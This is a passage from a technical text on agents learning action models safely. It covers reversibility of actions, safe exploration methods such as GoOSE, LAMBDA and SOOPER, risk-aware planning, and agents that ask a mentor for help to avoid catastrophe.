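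Chrpa and colleagues found a way to use less computation when testing whether one sequence of actions can undo a given action from every state where it applies. If the action changes only variables that appear in its preconditions, the test can ignore all other variables. Suppose a truck drives from A to B along a one-way road. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, driving those two roads always undoes the first drive. If no route leads back, the first drive is irreversible. If each place has room for only one truck, the return through C works only when C is free, so the driver has to check C before leaving A.

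These definitions cover only actions whose preconditions hold. Even if the drive from A to B is reversible, a truck that tries the road during a flood may get stuck. To cover failed attempts, the model has to include them among the action's possible outcomes. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues) extends reversibility to actions with several outcomes. An action is *weakly reversible* if the agent might get back from every outcome, and *strongly reversible* if it is sure to get back eventually.

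Even a strongly reversible action may not be harmless, because undoing it may have a very high cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that shops online. The agent can undo adding an item to the cart in at most one step. But if it places an order and the item ships, the agent has to return the item at a cost of 10, then find it again and put it back in the cart. The total cost is at least 12 and has no upper limit, because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it.

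The guarantee that the agent will eventually get back assumes that repeated attempts sometimes turn out differently. This is reasonable when chance decides the outcome. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, if an action fails because of something missing from the model, trying it again doesn't improve the odds. An agent that relies on retrying such an action may therefore never get back.

Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from benchmark problems. For 383 of them, they found a limit on the worst-case cost of undoing the action, and they showed that 158 were irreversible. For another 506, they found a way back that was certain to work eventually but had no cost limit, and 813 remained unclassified. These results used the true models, and an agent that is still learning could usually classify fewer actions.

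Such an agent must also choose which model to use for the check. A way back in the optimistic model is only a guess, because an action along it may fail after the agent has committed itself. If the pessimistic model has a way back from every possible outcome of a trial, including every failure, the agent can certainly return. If a complete optimistic model has no way back from a successful outcome, that outcome is irreversible. Listing the possible failures is difficult because neither model describes what a failed attempt changes, so someone has to supply the list or limit the possibilities by design.

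### How much optimism each kind of failure permits

The right amount of optimism depends on the worst result that the agent cannot rule out.

| Worst result | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Refused without effect | A card reader rejects the robot's card | Carry out whole optimistic plans, unless a successful step could trap it |
| Costly but reversible | A stack of plastic cups falls over | Test one uncertain action at a time, with a known way back |
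| Irreversible but bounded | A cheap glass breaks | Test on items it can spare, up to a fixed number |
| Catastrophic | Hot oil spills on a person | Use the optimistic model only to reason, ask or simulate |

When a failure is harmful but reversible, the loss from failure in the expected-value rule is the time and resources needed to undo it, including the time of anyone who has to help. The agent should observe the state again after each attempt.

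When the damage is permanent but bounded, the number of spare items limits how many times the robot can fail. If every failed lift breaks a glass and the robot has only two to spare, it should test one possible precondition at a time. Halving the candidates could break three glasses, as in the group-testing example with eight facts. Damage to the robot's only key is not bounded in this sense if every later task depends on that key.

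If failure would be catastrophic, the agent has no acceptable value for the harm to put into the rule. A low estimated probability of failure does not help much if the estimate comes from the same incomplete model. The agent should wait for a demonstration or get the information some other way.

The same action can belong in different rows of the table. Dropping a plastic cup on the floor is reversible, but dropping it into a running machine may not be. An agent cannot safely learn these differences by trial, so either a person has to supply them or the agent has to assume the worst. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may need human approval before an action whose recovery cost has no acceptable limit. For the robot in the dark hall, trying the door is harmless if the worst outcome is that the key won't turn. If the key could snap in the lock, the robot should first limit how hard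 its gripper can twist.

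## Exploring only where the agent can get back

A limit on the gripper's force protects the key, but the robot can also trap itself with an action that succeeds, such as entering a kitchen it can't leave. Research on *safe exploration*, most of it in reinforcement learning, addresses this danger by combining optimism and pessimism differently from NOAM or OLAM. The agent uses optimistic assumptions to choose what is worth learning about and pessimistic ones to decide where it may go to learn it.

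### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from how people learn risky skills. A novice pilot flies a model helicopter low enough to land safely if the motor stops. A skier avoids a slope into a valley with no lift. Exploration algorithms such as R-MAX don't take such precautions because they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so recover from every mistake.

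Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption with a constraint. The agent assigns a probability to each way the environment might work, and someone may recall the agent at a random moment. An exploration policy is safe at level 0.9 if the agent, when recalled, can get home with probability at least 0.9. The agent looks for the policy with the highest exploration bonus among those that meet the chosen safety level.

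The agent must also know which way back to take. In one example, the return route leads through one of two places, and the agent considers both equally likely. A way back certainly exists, but the agent isn't safe, because it can't tell which route is real. An agent with two models faces the same problem, because even if every surviving candidate model contains a way back, a different plan may work in each. A return plan that works in the pessimistic model works in all of them.

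If the kitchen robot applied this constraint to everything it did, it would never enter the kitchen. The constraint is meant for exploration, so the robot should finish its experiments in the hall and enter the kitchen last.

Deciding whether a safe way of exploring exists is NP-hard, so exact methods can be too slow on large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with the average of the possible environments and subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action does. This rules out every unsafe plan, but also some safe ones. In one small grid world, it doubled the estimated probability of failure.

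In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored 2 km by 1 km of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much each version of the method reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's map.

| Required probability of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
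|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. These figures come from a single stretch of terrain, but safe exploration also uncovered more of the map in randomly generated grid worlds. The best result came at a safety level of 0.70, which allows up to a 30% chance of losing the rover.

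### Extending the safe area towards a goal

An agent that can always get back may still be harmed on the way, so it also needs to avoid unsafe places. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested these two requirements separately on a smaller area of Mars. A rover that avoided steep ground but ignored the way back soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A rover that checked only for a way back did not rule out any location. The full method, which required both, explored over 80% of the area that the rover could reach safely.

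That method extends the safe area in every direction, including directions that don't matter for the task. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced a version called GoOSE that works towards a goal. The agent knows where each move leads, but not which states are safe. A state x is safe if its safety value q(x) is at least 0. For a rover, q could be the steepest slope it can safely handle minus the slope of the ground, in degrees. The agent starts with a few states known to be safe and can take noisy measurements of q in the states it visits. These measurements give a lower bound l and an upper bound u on q for each state.

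GoOSE uses the bounds to maintain two sets. If L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance and d(x, z) is the distance between x and z, then:

- The *pessimistic safe set* contains x if some state z already in the set satisfies l(z) − L · d(x, z) ≥ 0. The agent must also be able to reach x and return from it through safe states.
- The *optimistic safe set* uses u(z) in place of l(z) and subtracts a small tolerance for measurement error. It contains the states that might still turn out to be safe and reachable.

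The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm, which need not know anything about safety, proposes a target in the optimistic set.
2. If the target is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertain states outside the pessimistic set, for example by how cheaply the agent could get from each one to the target if the optimistic set were right.
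4. It finds the states inside the pessimistic set where a good measurement could prove the highest-ranked of these uncertain states safe. If no measurement could do that, it moves down the ranking.
5. The agent goes to the most uncertain of the states it has found and takes a measurement.
6. GoOSE updates both sets and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the target joins the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the learning algorithm proposes another.

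Suppose a rover knows that the safety value at its current position is between 5 and 7 degrees, and that this value changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. Everywhere within 5 / 2 = 2.5 metres is certainly safe, and ignoring the tolerance, places up to 3.5 metres away might be. A target 3 metres away is therefore in the optimistic set only. The rover drives 2 metres towards it and measures a value between 3 and 4. Everywhere within 1.5 metres of the new position is therefore certainly safe, so the rover can drive the remaining metre to the target.

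The rover never took a risk, even to run its test. OLAM also travels on known ground, but it tests by attempting actions that may fail. GoOSE draws a conclusion about an unvisited state by testing one already known to be safe.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state. They also prove an upper bound on the number of measurements it needs before every state in the optimistic set is also in the pessimistic one. At that point, the agent has found everything it can safely reach from its starting states, up to the chosen accuracy, but it will never find a safe area that can be reached only by crossing unsafe states.

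In 64 simulated trips on Mars, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as the 2016 method to find a first safe path to the goal. A competing method, SEO, needed 38% and had much lower travel costs, but it isn't guaranteed to find a path. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs, because Turchetta and colleagues found L hard to estimate in practice, so they relied on the confidence bounds alone and set them less cautiously than the theorem requires.

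### What could replace smoothness for preconditions

GoOSE depends on nearby states being about equally safe, but with preconditions, a single fact can decide whether an action works. Suppose an attempt to open a door scores 1 if it works and −1 if it fails, and the distance between two states is the number of facts in which they differ. Taking away the key changes one fact and lowers the score by 2, so L must be at least 2. A success then guarantees safety only within a distance of at most 1/2, which includes only the state where the robot succeeded.

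The form of the preconditions can partly replace smoothness. If they are lists of facts that must all hold, opening the door once in the dark and once with a full hand shows that the robot can also open it in the dark with a full hand.

However, the robot can't extend its pessimistic model by taking only actions the model already allows, the way GoOSE extends its safe set. A slope measurement shows how much margin is left, but a door opening doesn't show which of the facts present were unnecessary. A suitable sensor could make such an extension possible for numeric preconditions. For example, a robot that measures the strain on its motors while climbing a ramp with 10 kg might be able to infer that 11 kg is safe before trying it.

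Analogy is another possible replacement. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020), an agent that is unsure about an action at the edge of its safe area looks for similar actions in similar states inside that area and explores those instead. Lifted action models already contain such analogies, since they apply the same rule to every door. The kitchen robot could therefore learn whether its key works in the dark by trying it on a cupboard, where a broken lock would matter little. But a bad analogy can lead to a wrong conclusion. If the kitchen door has a light sensor and the cupboard doesn't, a success at the cupboard makes the pessimistic model unsafe.

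### Optimistic about rewards, pessimistic about costs

An agent that has to learn how its body and surroundings move may have no map on which to mark a safe area. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) instead applies optimism to reward and pessimism to safety. Its agent, LAMBDA, learns a model of its environment from camera images and draws five versions that fit its experience. It simulates its behaviour in each version, then takes the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five estimates of unsafe events, such as collisions. It looks for behaviour that keeps the reward estimate high and the safety estimate within an acceptable limit. The agent therefore favours a promising but uncertain route unless one of the versions predicts too many collisions.

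As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six simulated tasks in which robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without hitting obstacles. LAMBDA was the only method to keep the average cost within the limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode in all six tasks, though it failed to learn to push the box to its goal. It trained for one or two million steps per task, while the earlier methods trained for 10 million, or 100 million on the robot that was hardest to control.

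LAMBDA met the cost limit only at the end of training. Early on, all five versions of its model may be wrong in the same way, so even the highest of their cost estimates may be too low. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy already known to be safe, perhaps one trained in a simulator. Before each new action, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is within the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

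Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If taking a bold action and then following the cautious policy would use at most 5 more, the total is at most 9 and the agent may try the action. If it could use 7 more, the total could reach 11 and the agent may not. NOAM plans cautiously first and turns to optimistic planning when that fails, whereas SOOPER acts boldly as long as it can still switch to the cautious policy without exceeding the budget.

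SOOPER trains its bold policy optimistically inside the learned model. It gives a bonus for uncertain situations and ends each simulated run where the cautious policy would have to take over. It then adds only the reward the cautious policy would be sure to get from there, so the agent learns to avoid needing that policy whenever a better safe route exists.

Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, with high probability, and that the agent's average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a smooth environment with known limits on how fast it changes, a model with accurate uncertainty estimates, and a cautious policy that is safe. They also trained a remote-controlled racing car to drive around three tyres to a goal. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of its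 cautious policy and met the safety constraint throughout. The car went back to a starting position after each episode, and the researchers leave learning without such resets as an open problem.

### Planning with the chance of breakage

All these methods set a limit on danger. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (Curtis, Matheos and colleagues, 2024) instead lets a robot weigh danger against the benefits of acting. Its planner, TAMPURA, receives a description of each action's certain and possible effects. For example, picking up an object certainly removes it from its place, and may leave it in the robot's hand or break it. The probabilities of these possible effects depend on whether the robot believes the object is glass.

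TAMPURA first plans as if it could choose which of the possible effects occurs, as a planner can with Aineto and Scala's complete model. The resulting plans are too optimistic to carry out because they assume, for example, that no glass ever breaks, so TAMPURA uses them only to decide what to simulate. It records how often each effect occurs in simulation and builds a small model with these probabilities. It then computes the best policy for that model, carries out the first action and updates its beliefs.

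With the optimistic plans, the robot doesn't have to simulate everything it could do, and the probabilities prevent it from assuming those plans will work. Curtis and colleagues report that TAMPURA did significantly better than planners that consider only one outcome per action, and better than reinforcement learning, on tasks where risk and missing information matter. They also ran it on real robots that searched through clutter and worked near a person.

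TAMPURA requires engineers to list what can go wrong. It learns how likely each listed failure is, but it can't account for one that nobody listed. It also has no absolute limit on risk, so if a task is valuable enough, the best policy may include a small chance of breaking a glass.

### Why trying everything ends in destruction

An agent could reject all these restrictions because the best actions may lie outside the safe area. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove what happens to an agent that never rules this out. They study *asymptotically optimal* agents, which, in every environment that a computer program could describe, eventually do as well as any agent could from their current position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent caught in a trap meets it by doing the best it can there.

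The argument has three premises:

1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
2. The real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible.
3. The agent keeps encountering recognizable situations in which some fixed course of action has at least a certain chance, such as 1%, of destroying it.

Suppose the agent tries that course of action only a finite number of times. Now imagine a second environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more try would bring maximal rewards forever. A program could describe this environment. The agent would miss those rewards, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the first premise. It must therefore try the dangerous course infinitely many times. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the probability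 that it survives n tries is at most 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

The agent can avoid destruction only if the third premise stops being true, which happens when it no longer has any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can lose all such opportunities only by losing much of its power to act. They conclude that the agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

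The theorem depends mostly on the first premise. An action-model learner would never consider the imagined environment where the thousandth identical attempt brings paradise. If an action has failed in a given state, the learner concludes that it will always fail there, so it needs only finitely many experiments and the theorem doesn't apply. But a finite number can still be too many. An agent that runs 100 experiments, each with a 1% chance of destroying it, has a 63% chance of being destroyed.

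Cohen and colleagues take the result as a reason to give up asymptotic optimality as a goal. An agent may reasonably decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, even though it might then miss something better. They also propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself but lets a mentor choose the action when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. The mentor need not be an expert but must be trusted not to cause a disaster.

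### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Mentee has to keep track of probabilities for every environment it considers possible, which is impractical in complex settings. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a simpler rule, in which the agent asks for help when its situation differs too much from those it has already asked about. The paper defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. Even 99.9% per step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, so the agent has to keep its total risk low, not just its average risk per step.

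Asking the mentor doesn't help if the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections and let the right action in each section be independent of the right action in the others. An agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations never asks about most sections, so it has to guess in them. In the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

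They therefore assume that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn, and that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent learns to predict the mentor's action. It takes the predicted action only if it has seen the mentor choose that action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. As the number of steps grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

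*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. In the paper's example, an agent has two actions, one leading to "Heaven" forever and the other to "Hell". Without help, it can't know which action leads where. An agent that ends up in Hell still counts as asymptotically optimal, since nothing it does there makes a difference. Plaut and colleagues instead compare it with a mentor who started from the same place and went to Heaven, so by their measure it has failed badly.

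The guarantee is weaker when a situation takes more numbers to describe. If it takes n numbers, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions for n = 1 but about 534,000 for n = 10, so the agent might ask on more than half of its steps. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar situations are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to detecting inputs unlike those seen before, an unsolved problem in machine learning. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks. Since the agent aims only to match the mentor, it inherits the mentor's mistakes.

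The assumption about similar situations raises the same problem as smoothness did for preconditions. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly treat the second spot as familiar. They reply that a better description of the spots would distinguish them, but someone has to find that description.

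The kitchen robot can use the pessimistic model to recognize unfamiliar situations. A situation is unfamiliar if the model doesn't allow the action the robot needs, even if only one fact is different. If the robot asks for a solution only when it has no safe plan, it will ask for at most 25, the limit given earlier, however long it works. That limit assumes that preconditions are lists of facts, which is a much stronger assumption than similarity.
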